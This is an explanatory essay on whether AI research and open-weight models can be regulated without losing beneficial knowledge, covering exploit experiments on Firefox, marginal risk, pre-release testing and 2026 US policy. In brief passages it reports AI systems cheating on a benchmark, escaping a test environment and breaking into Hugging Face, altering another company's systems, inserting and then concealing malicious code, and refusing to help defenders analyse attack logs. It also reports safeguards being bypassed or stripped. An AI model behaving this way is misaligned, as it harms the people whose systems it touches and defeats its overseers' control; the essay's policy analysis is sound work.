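# Can AI research and open-weight models be regulated without restricting beneficial knowledge?

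## What is being regulated, and what knowledge is at stake

Governments that want to prevent dangerous uses of artificial intelligence (AI) can restrict what researchers study, what they publish, which trained models companies release and who may use those models. Many of the abilities that worry regulators are dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends, so a rule aimed at misuse may also block work in medicine, security or science. Finding flaws in software is a well-documented case, with examples of both beneficial and harmful use involving the web browser Firefox in 2026.

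In April, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 security flaws that its engineers had found using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla argued that lowering the cost of finding flaws favours defenders. An attacker needs only one flaw and can spend months of expert labour looking for it, while a defender has to look everywhere. Once searching costs little, the defender can do so, and the number of flaws is finite.

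Six months later, a team at the research group Epoch AI attacked the same browser with a different model, GLM 5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had published in August (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Firefox's code is public, so fixes appear there before the update reaches users. The team gave these fixes to GLM 5.3, which worked out the flaws and built a web page that copied a file from the computer of anyone who visited it. The attack worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It cost about $1,000 in computing for each version, after the team had spent over $100,000 on preparation and trials. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, at similar expense.

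Anthropic's model can also be used for attack, and Z.ai's for defence. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview, given 18 published Firefox fixes, produced eight working attacks, though only against the browser's JavaScript engine and not the full browser. The Epoch AI experiment found a flaw that Mozilla had not known about, and Mozilla repaired it on 27 October. A ban on AI that finds software flaws would have prevented both the attacks and the repair. To prevent only the attacks, a regulator has to separate good uses from bad ones, and how well that can work depends on what exactly the rule controls.

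### Weights, and what it means to release them

A language model is a very large calculation, and its weights are the numbers in it that are set during training. They hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has three trillion weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At half a byte each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk drive, although running a model of that size takes specialised hardware.

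With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and users reach the model only through the developer's servers or a partner's. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, close accounts, or run a classifier, a separate program that flags and blocks certain requests or answers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. Moonshot, for example, released the weights of an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 27 July 2026 (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). People can run such a model on their own machines, on rented cloud computers or through a specialised hosting company. By default the original developer sees none of this use, though a hosting company knows which models it runs and could do some monitoring.

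"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight." *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reserves "open source" for releases that include the code, the training data and the methods, and notes that many models advertised as open leave out the data or part of the code. Someone who has only the weights can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it or do some kinds of research on it. For example, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers must compare a model with its training data to learn whether it has amplified a bias in that data.

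A developer cannot take published weights back. Kapoor and colleagues explain that it can ask the sites distributing them to stop, but people who have already downloaded copies can keep them and pass them directly to others. Licence terms offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military uses, but its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes anyway. Built-in refusals are also unreliable, because fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data, can remove them at little cost. Özcan and colleagues cite evidence that well-meaning users sometimes weaken these refusals by accident.

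Governments may still be able to limit access to a model after its release, even though the developer cannot reverse the release. An August 2026 essay in Tech Policy Press argued that most people get weights from a few platforms, such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a ban can reach all of these. The argument is strongest for the largest models, which few people could run at home. It is weaker for foreign states and well-funded criminal groups with their own hardware, which may be the users who matter most.

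### Who publishes open-weight models, and who uses them

Meta popularised open-weight language models with Llama in 2023, and DeepSeek's R1 drew attention to Chinese ones in early 2025, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists Z.ai's GLM, Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. The leading American open-weight model was Ergo, whose weights Amazon had released two days earlier. OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight models but keep their most capable systems closed.

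Companies have commercial reasons to give weights away. Hosting firms around the world can run a published model on their own machines, so it can reach more users than the developer could serve with its own computing power. In China's case, Sharma sees a longer-term strategy of giving away the model, selling the services around it, and benefiting from the resulting dependence.

Open-weight models attract users partly because of their price. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that for many routine tasks a cheaper model is good enough and can cost up to 50 times less. Users also choose these models for confidentiality, since a hospital or bank can run one without sending its records to anybody. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes how a security team can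 use one on code and logs that must not leave the building. The team then has to supply its own monitoring and access controls.

Researchers need weights for work that a closed service does not permit. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, requires access to the weights. Repeating an experiment requires the same model, but companies regularly retire closed models. Kapoor and colleagues also mention a group that had to use models without safety filters because it was simulating human behaviour online, including toxic speech.

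Public bodies both study and promote open-weight models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the hacking ability and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The US Department of Energy runs a Genesis Open Models Initiative to encourage open-weight models, which Hedlin would like the government to support through purchasing.

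### Five points at which a rule can act

A government can regulate AI research directions, published papers or code, training data, model weights, or access to hosted models, and each choice puts different knowledge at risk.

A rule on research direction forbids a line of work or withholds funding from it. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. A government could prohibit that kind of training. The knowledge lost would be future discoveries, including defensive ones. Nobody can list these in advance, so the loss is unusually hard to estimate.

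Rules on publication cover papers and code that already exist, and they prevent other people from checking a result, building on it or taking warning from it. The Firefox fixes show how hard it can be to separate beneficial knowledge from harmful knowledge, since the same public code protects users and shows attackers where to look. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep security fixes private until they can ship them, a delay of days or weeks that does outsiders little harm. A general ban on publishing attack methods would go much further. It might well have suppressed their study and that of Xiao and colleagues, both of which gave software makers a reason to ship fixes faster.

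Rules on training data work through data filtering, in which the developer removes chosen material so that the model never learns it. A model trained without attack code should be less useful to attackers, but also to security analysts investigating a break-in, because filtering withholds the material from the model whatever the user's purpose.

A rule on weights can forbid publication, delay it or attach conditions. Z.ai voluntarily withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards while selected security partners worked with the model. A permanent ban would do far more harm than a short delay, because it would end the private use of models on confidential records and much of the interpretability and repeatable research described above.

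Controls on hosted access leave the model with its developer and limit who can use it. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Legitimate users lose out if they aren't selected, as might happen to a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program, or if a classifier mistakes their honest requests for an attack.

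The later a rule applies, the more a decision-maker can know about the user and the purpose before refusing. A company that hosts a model can examine individual requests, while an official who bans a research programme has to guess at every future use of it. But late controls are also the easiest to evade. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, report that five months after the restricted launch of Mythos Preview, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 offered strong abilities of the same type to anyone. Limits on who could use Mythos Preview therefore did not restrict anyone for whom GLM-5.3 was good enough. In the team's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

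### Marginal risk, coverage and overblocking

The danger of releasing a model depends on its marginal risk, which is the harm the release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and sources. Kapoor and colleagues built a framework around this idea that compares open models with closed models and with older technology such as web search. In early 2024 they found that most studies of misuse had not made this comparison properly, and they judged the marginal risk from automated detection of software flaws to be low. The models they considered were far weaker than those of 2026.

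The risk added by publishing a model's weights can depend on what the release is compared with. Ament and colleagues paid for online access to GLM 5.3 to attack Firefox, and no provider, including Z.ai, refused them. In that experiment, publishing the weights added little risk compared with Z.ai's own service, except that Z.ai could still tighten restrictions on its service but not on copies of the weights. Publication added a great deal of risk compared with a closed service that refuses such requests, or with the specialist such an attack used to require. The baseline also changes as models are released. Once GLM 5.3 is public, the next equally capable open-weight model adds almost no marginal risk, and a series of releases can raise the total danger considerably even if each seems harmless compared with the one before.

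Marginal risk describes a release. Judging a restriction requires two other measures: coverage, the share of harmful use it stops, and overblocking, the share of legitimate use it stops.

Suppose that a hosted model receives 10,000 requests a month for help with software flaws, 100 from attackers and 9,900 from honest users. A new classifier blocks 80 of the attackers' requests and 495 of the honest ones. Now suppose that an open-weight model of similar skill is also available. Attackers take 60 of their 80 blocked requests to that model and succeed. Honest users do the same with only 99 of their 495, because many employers forbid unapproved models.

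| Invented figures | If nobody can switch | If some users switch |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped, of 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Legitimate requests stopped, of 9,900 | 495 | 396 |
| Coverage | 80% | 20% |
| Overblocking | 5% | 4% |
| Legitimate requests lost per harmful one stopped | 6.2 | 19.8 |

Even in the better case, 86% of the blocked requests are honest because honest requests are much more common. Switching then cuts coverage by three quarters but barely changes overblocking. A company that looked only at its own logs would still report 80% coverage.

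The bottom row shows how many legitimate requests are blocked for each harmful one stopped, and whether that number is acceptable depends on the harm. A government might accept blocking thousands of legitimate requests to stop one that would help start an epidemic, but refuse to block ten to stop a petty fraud. Real figures for either rate are hard to get because attackers hide what they do, and researchers who drop a project after a model refuses to help usually leave no record of it.

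### Three positions

*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the US and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to restrict open-weight models. There are three broad views on what governments should do. Supporters of openness, including the companies that signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), want research and weights to stay open and protections to be tied to demonstrated harms. Supporters of testing, such as Özcan and colleagues, want developers to show that a capable model is safe enough before they release it, and the result to determine how open the release is. Supporters of a halt want governments to stop some lines of AI research because they doubt that tests or access rules could contain what that research would produce.

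## The case for leaving research and weights open

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter making the case for openness to American policymakers. Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 about a week earlier and that officials in Washington were raising the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia led the effort, and the other first signatories included Meta, IBM, Mozilla, Palantir and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

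Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend (Axios, 2026, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and a day later Microsoft reported more than 270, including Amazon and the research group EleutherAI. Anthropic did not sign; its chief executive agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claims about safety. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

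Many signatories have money at stake. Axios points out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. OpenAI and Google mostly sell closed models, but they gave up little by signing, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing weights. The letter cites no studies, so evidence for its claims has to come from elsewhere.

### Access, competition and control

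The signatories argue first that open weights let a start-up, university or public body build on an advanced model without training one. The saving is large even for old models. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. Users of open models can also pay for a frontier model only when a task needs one.

Supporters also argue that open weights increase competition. If many firms can adapt and host the same model, they compete on price and service, and so do the firms that sell them computing power and applications. Kapoor and colleagues agree that open weights have this effect on products built on top of models, but doubt that they do much to reduce concentration in AI chipmaking, Nvidia's own market.

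Control matters most to organisations that build their work around a model. A company that has adapted a closed model to its business can lose that work if the provider raises prices or retires the model, whereas with open weights it keeps a working copy. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander extends the point to individuals. He argues that users can truly own an AI only if its weights are open, and that otherwise a few companies decide what everyone's AI may do. Alexander is not enthusiastic about open weights and doubts they will be sustainable in the long run, but he thinks their supporters deserve a chance to try.

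### Inspection, and the problem of repair

The letter's boldest claim is that openness may make AI safer. Attackers can breach or misuse closed models, which can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Relying on a few such models creates single points of failure. With open weights, many independent researchers can look for faults and develop safeguards.

The signatories gained an example that same month, when OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios reported that commercial closed models refused, on security grounds, to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself. A closed service with an exemption for vetted defenders could have met the same need, but only if Hugging Face had enrolled before the attack.

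The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The comparison is weakest when something needs fixing. A programmer who finds a flaw in an open-source program can write a correction, which the project's maintainers can add to the official version for everyone who updates. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) explains that this process does not work for weights because outsiders usually lack the training data, so they cannot trace a fault to its cause or predict how a correction would affect the rest of the model. They can add guardrails, but other people can remove them. The original developer can publish a better version, though the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that nothing guarantees anyone will adopt it.

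Nobody can force users of open-source software to update either, but they usually want to, because a security hole in a company's browser, for example, endangers the company itself. A criminal who uses a model against other people has good reason to keep the old copy or look for a more dangerous one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models that people have deliberately stripped of their safeguards.

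The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reply that defenders with comparable models can find and repair the weaknesses that attackers would use. Mozilla could not recall GLM 5.3, but it could repair the Firefox flaw that Epoch AI's team had found with it. Kapoor and colleagues add that closed models have a similar weakness when developers let customers fine-tune them, because customers can train the safeguards away. The developer of a closed model can still withdraw fine-tuning access later.

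The reply is fairly strong when the target is software, because a repair can reach most users within days or weeks. It is much weaker when the target is a person whose face appears in a faked sexual image, because there is nothing to repair. Outside inspection has a similar limit, since what researchers learn from one model can improve the next but doesn't change the copies already in circulation.

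### What a government would have to show first

The letter asks for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". The marginal-risk argument makes that demand somewhat more specific. Kapoor and colleagues divided the argument into six steps, and their analysis of sexual images made without the subject's consent shows how the steps work.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it was mostly individuals altering pictures of people they knew or of public figures.
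2. Establish how much of the harm exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques.
3. List the existing defences, such as the removal of known images by social media platforms.
4. Show what open models add. Users could fine-tune one to depict a particular person and pass it to people with no technical skill, and real victims had already suffered. The authors judged this marginal risk considerable.
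5. Ask how easily defences could adapt. Many of these image models ran on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread was generally not feasible. Action against models made specially for the purpose, and against distribution of the images, was.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. The authors expected misuse of the models already released to continue whatever safeguards later ones had.

Even where a marginal risk was proven, the paper did not recommend restricting general-purpose weights, because a restriction would have come too late to help. Under this argument, evidence of danger is not enough to justify a restriction. A government would also have to show that a release would let some identifiable group do harm that it could not do with existing tools, that defenders could not adapt in time, and that withholding the weights would make a difference.

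Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven misuse studies they examined omitted or only partly completed at least one step, but they added that an incomplete study could still be right.

The US government adopted much the same test in July 2024. President Biden had ordered a report on open weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, had received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) found too little evidence to determine whether restrictions were warranted or to rule them out in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks rose, possibly by restricting access to models. Supporters of openness can cite the report against a ban in 2024, but it does not support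 a permanent rule against restrictions.

Both documents are now out of date. The low estimate for software flaws rested partly on there being no known case of malicious users automating the search for them with an open model. That estimate needs to be redone after Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox, but the six steps are still useful.

Timing is the harder problem. NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model had been developed or released. Its partial solution was to watch closed models for early warnings, since open ones were likely to match them "within months or years". Some public commenters estimated the gap at six months to a year and a half. Raschka's estimate for December 2026 is about three months, which leaves a government little time to run tests, consult anyone and write a rule.

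In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander offers a reason to wait anyway. He argues that governments dislike preparing for threats but react strongly once harm occurs, and that harm from AI misuse will probably grow gradually. The first serious wave of AI-assisted hacking would cost billions of dollars and prompt a political response long before anything worse happened. Alexander concedes that biological attacks may not fit this pattern, because they are so rare that AI could go from slightly useful to extremely useful between one attempt and the next. Another difficulty is that a ban passed after a disaster would cover only later releases.

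### Research that depends on open weights

The harm done by a restriction is easier to measure in science than in most other fields, because researchers name the models they use in their papers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) identifies which kinds of research need the weights. A closed model is enough to show that some AI system can do a task, but it is no use for interpretability research.

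Closed models limit what researchers can learn. Measurements of a model's performance may not hold for long. On a test of recognising prime numbers, results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Researchers also cannot be sure what they have measured, because the provider may add hidden instructions, filters and search tools. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a researcher would want to know how confident the model is. Most methods for estimating this use the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers, which a fully closed service does not supply.

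Providers could solve part of this problem without publishing weights, by keeping old versions available and letting users choose among them, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that gave the necessary assurances.

In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) identified the models used in 74,029 papers from the main archive of research on language processing. Of the papers published since 2023, 53.6% used at least one open-weight model and 47.8% used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Among all the papers that used those companies' closed models, 71.6% relied on at least one version that the provider had since marked for retirement, and 34.3% on one that it had already shut down. For 1,348 papers, every such model had been shut down, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service. Researchers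 who had used open weights and kept a copy could still rerun theirs.

The median open-weight model in these papers had eight billion weights, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion, so a rule that covered only the largest models would not affect most of this research. It would still hurt people who study how the most capable models behave, including those trying to make them safer.

Other sciences use open weights heavily too. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 that used language models as research tools or studied them. In the first half of 2026, open-weight models appeared in 44.0% of the papers that used a single family of models, and in 87.2% of those that used several.

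These figures are better read as an upper limit on the research that a restriction would stop than as evidence that researchers value openness itself. Dunivin attributes the recent growth to good Chinese models that happen to be open-weight, above all Alibaba's Qwen, while use of Meta's Llama and the French Mistral fell from 2025 to 2026. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model. Many researchers may have chosen on price, language or convenience, and some could switch to a closed model without much loss. The figures also don't show how many chose open weights to keep their data confidential.

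### Where users go when weights are restricted

Some supporters of openness argue that restrictions would not achieve even their safety goals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) starts from the shortage of computing power outside a few countries. Only 30 countries have public cloud regions with the processors AI needs, and China and the United States together have 49 such regions, nearly as many as the rest of the world combined. Most governments therefore cannot train a leading model. They can send their data to a foreign provider, or download a smaller open-weight model and adapt it to their own language and institutions on ordinary servers.

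Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects some users to turn to unapproved tools and informal channels if rich countries close off the second option and offer no supervised substitute. Others would become more dependent on foreign clouds or move to providers beyond the reach of Western regulators. Much of the activity would continue, but with less oversight.

The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 security leaders in which 69% suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Both show people getting round controls, but they don't show what happens when a government restricts weights, or what share of harmful use would stop rather than move elsewhere. Whether a restriction is worth having depends largely on that share. Gomes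 accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may cancel the gain where no governed alternative exists.

So far, open weights seem to have helped researchers in poorer countries less than the argument for openness suggests. Dong and colleagues found that open-weight models made up a larger share of use in richer countries, and that Brazil had the lowest share among the 20 countries and regions with the most research in their sample. Running open weights requires local hardware, which paid access to a closed model does not. Still, a restriction would remove an option that researchers in poorer countries now have.

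Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. It argues that if the United States stopped its own companies from releasing weights, foreign governments and universities would build on Chinese models instead. This is a good argument against restricting American developers alone, but a weaker one against a rule that China also adopted.

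Most of these writers do want some control, but on something other than the weights. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* argues that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. That may be true, but no provider refused Epoch AI's requests to attack Firefox, so providers would need a stronger incentive to stop abuse.

Gomes would put the controls in the chips. Tamper-resistant modules would record large training runs and check in periodically with a licensing authority, which could restrict any chip that failed to report. Most existing chips lack such modules and will stay in use for years. Gomes also acknowledges that governments could use the system for surveillance or against commercial rivals. The proposal gives up more openness than its title suggests, because one of its starting rules would tie the most capable models to registered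 installations to prevent unauthorised copying. Anyone could still download and run a small model freely, but the July letter calls for the same freedom with advanced models.

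## The case for testing capable models before release

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the openness letter three days after it appeared, in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. He denied that the company had ever wanted to ban open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to go through mandatory safety testing before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

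Supporters of openness want governments to show harm before they restrict anything. Amodei's rule would produce the evidence earlier, while the developer still holds the only copy of the weights. It partly addresses the timing problem that NTIA left unresolved in 2024.

Anthropic sells closed models, so its business would benefit from a test that is harder for open models to pass. Others without that interest hold much the same view. MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* but wants them to face the same review as closed ones. Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, would use test results to decide how open a release can be.

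### Why open and closed models would face the same tests

MacCarthy's best example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's internal systems after a contractor mistakenly left it with internet access during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why a business decision to publish should excuse the newer model from the checks the older one needed.

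Amodei thinks open-weight models may carry a higher risk of misuse, but he wants tests to determine whether they do. He also rejects the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

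A test can settle only part of that dispute. It can measure how much a model helps with dangerous laboratory work, but not how fast health authorities would respond to an outbreak. Someone still has to combine the result with a judgment about defences, as Kapoor and colleagues' six steps require.

### From threshold to decision

A testing rule needs a threshold to separate the models that must undergo full testing from the rest. Ideally the threshold would measure dangerous ability directly, but nobody knows what a model can do until they have tested it, so regulators need a quick first screen, such as a short benchmark or the amount of computing used in training. Size alone is a poor guide, though it rules out many harmless models. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in 2025 were about 400 times larger than others.

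The full tests that Amodei proposes cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, here meaning whether a model stays within what its developers and users intend. For cyberattacks, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses tasks that each test a specific skill, at four levels of difficulty. It also uses simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself.

Biological tests often try to measure uplift, which is how much better people perform when a model helps them. Uplift is close to marginal risk and is hard to measure well. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift, so a rule passed today would rely on methods that are still changing.

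Alignment tests check for behaviour that nobody asked for. MacCarthy cites an AISI report in which an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, then tried to conceal what it had done when it was discovered. This behaviour matters for open-weight models too, because a well-meaning user who runs one privately may be the only person monitoring it.

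Moonshot's Kimi K3 went through part of this process in July 2026. Moonshot offered the model as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and CAISI tested its hacking ability, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes. The Decoder quotes their finding that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no active defence, so a real network might have stopped the attack. TechInformed reports that the model's safeguards did not keep it from attempting attacks.

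Moonshot then published the weights. No rule specified whether the result should block release, and the right decision isn't obvious. The Decoder reports that neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 achieved a full exploit, an attack that lets an intruder run any program on the target, while the leading American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks. A regulator worried about village clinics might have blocked Kimi K3 even if one worried about banks allowed it.

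One objection to testing is that it can easily miss abilities, as the Kimi K3 result shows. A model with a true success rate of 7% would fail all of 41 independent, equally hard tasks about one time in twenty. Even an attacker with a 1% chance against each target would break into at least one of 100 targets 63% of the time. More trials would reduce the uncertainty, but they take time and money.

Test results also depend on how much effort the testers make. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox worked only after expensive preparation and trials. Testers with a few weeks and a smaller budget could easily have concluded that GLM 5.3 was incapable of such attacks. A pass therefore means that a particular team could not produce the dangerous behaviour in the time it had. That may be enough for a closed model, because the developer can tighten the safeguards if someone later finds a better method. An open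 release needs a wider margin of safety because the developer cannot correct the mistake.

### Testing what a model could become

Testers of a closed model can examine the service that people will use, including its refusals and classifiers. People who download a model's weights can discard these safeguards and train the model further, so a meaningful test of an open release has to cover what a competent attacker could modify the model to do.

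Özcan and colleagues recount that OpenAI delayed the 2025 release of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, for more safety testing and fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks. OpenAI released it after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Government testers use similar methods. NIST (2026) reported in May that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed.

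Tests should measure what an open model can do with its safeguards removed. If it still can't help much with a serious attack, it matters less that people can remove them. This is a reply to some people's argument that safety rules for open models are pointless because anyone can strip out the safeguards. MacCarthy replies that closed models have the same weakness, through fine-tuning or through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. His reply is weaker because developers of closed models can cut off access.

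The test needs a careful standard of harm. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that the guardrails were gone, but a tester would also need to check whether the answer was correct and whether it added anything to published sources.

OpenAI's standard for gpt-oss had a different weakness, because it compared the model with others on the market. Özcan and colleagues call this a moving target. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. A shared standard would define in advance which abilities make a model too dangerous to publish.

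### What follows a failed test

If a model fails testing before publication, its developer can still keep the weights private and sell access through a monitored service, or remove the dangerous ability and try again, if that is technically possible. Özcan and colleagues suggest intermediate tiers of access for models that are risky but scientifically useful. Credentialed researchers could apply to download the weights under security rules, much as they now apply for sensitive health data from the UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that prevents them from copying its weights.

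Thinking Machines Lab, a company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed a similar sequence. SmarterX describes it as starting with a monitored service and ending with open weights, with each step depending on evidence from the one before. A staged release gives outsiders time to find problems the first tests missed. However, the people who most need private copies, such as hospitals with confidential records, must wait until the last step.

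Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe enough to publish. Their position is therefore more restrictive than "tiered" might suggest. If models keep getting more capable and safeguards for open weights do not improve, the top tier could stay closed permanently.

A failure discovered after a model's release is much harder to act on. MacCarthy wants a ban on models that fail testing, enforced through download platforms and cloud companies. He compares this to gun laws and laws against child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though some people break them. A ban would push a dangerous model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary companies.

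Ordinary companies, however, rarely cause the harm. Amodei makes this point against the proposal to bar American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, arguing that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Such a ban has high overblocking and low coverage. MacCarthy's version would do somewhat better because it also applies to hosting services. Under it, Epoch AI's team would have needed its own hardware to attack Firefox. That requirement would stop some amateurs but not a foreign intelligence service.

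Testing a model is most useful before anyone downloads it, so a rule that lets developers publish first and test afterwards gives up most of the benefit, even if the penalties are severe.

### The American framework of 2026

The United States built part of such a system in the summer of 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order followed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain its main steps in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold. The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model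 to "trusted partners" chosen in collaboration with the government, and a wider release can follow.

Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) report in *New AI Executive Order* that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. They also note that the benchmark could replace the computing thresholds the government had relied on. That would be an improvement, since the benchmark measures what worries people. But it covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous only in biology might not cross the threshold.

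The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. Just Security explains that the president could not have created one alone, because the administration would need authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights still regards the benchmark as a basis for a workable mandatory system, which would need a way to tell when a model had become dangerous.

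It soon became doubtful that the arrangement was voluntary. Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI complied, and on 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that OpenAI had little choice, because the Commerce Department had just used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. The Center wants Congress to replace the arrangement with a law that might let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

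On 4 August, officials showed companies the framework the order had called for, but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it applied to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defined neither term clearly. During the review, a company would limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs. The framework excluded open models and stated that nothing in it restricted them after release.

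The exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds because the government would skip the models that developers can't change or withdraw after release, while examining those they can. Defenders could argue on competitive grounds that a voluntary review would slow American open models down while Chinese ones went ahead, but exempting the American models would not make them any safer.

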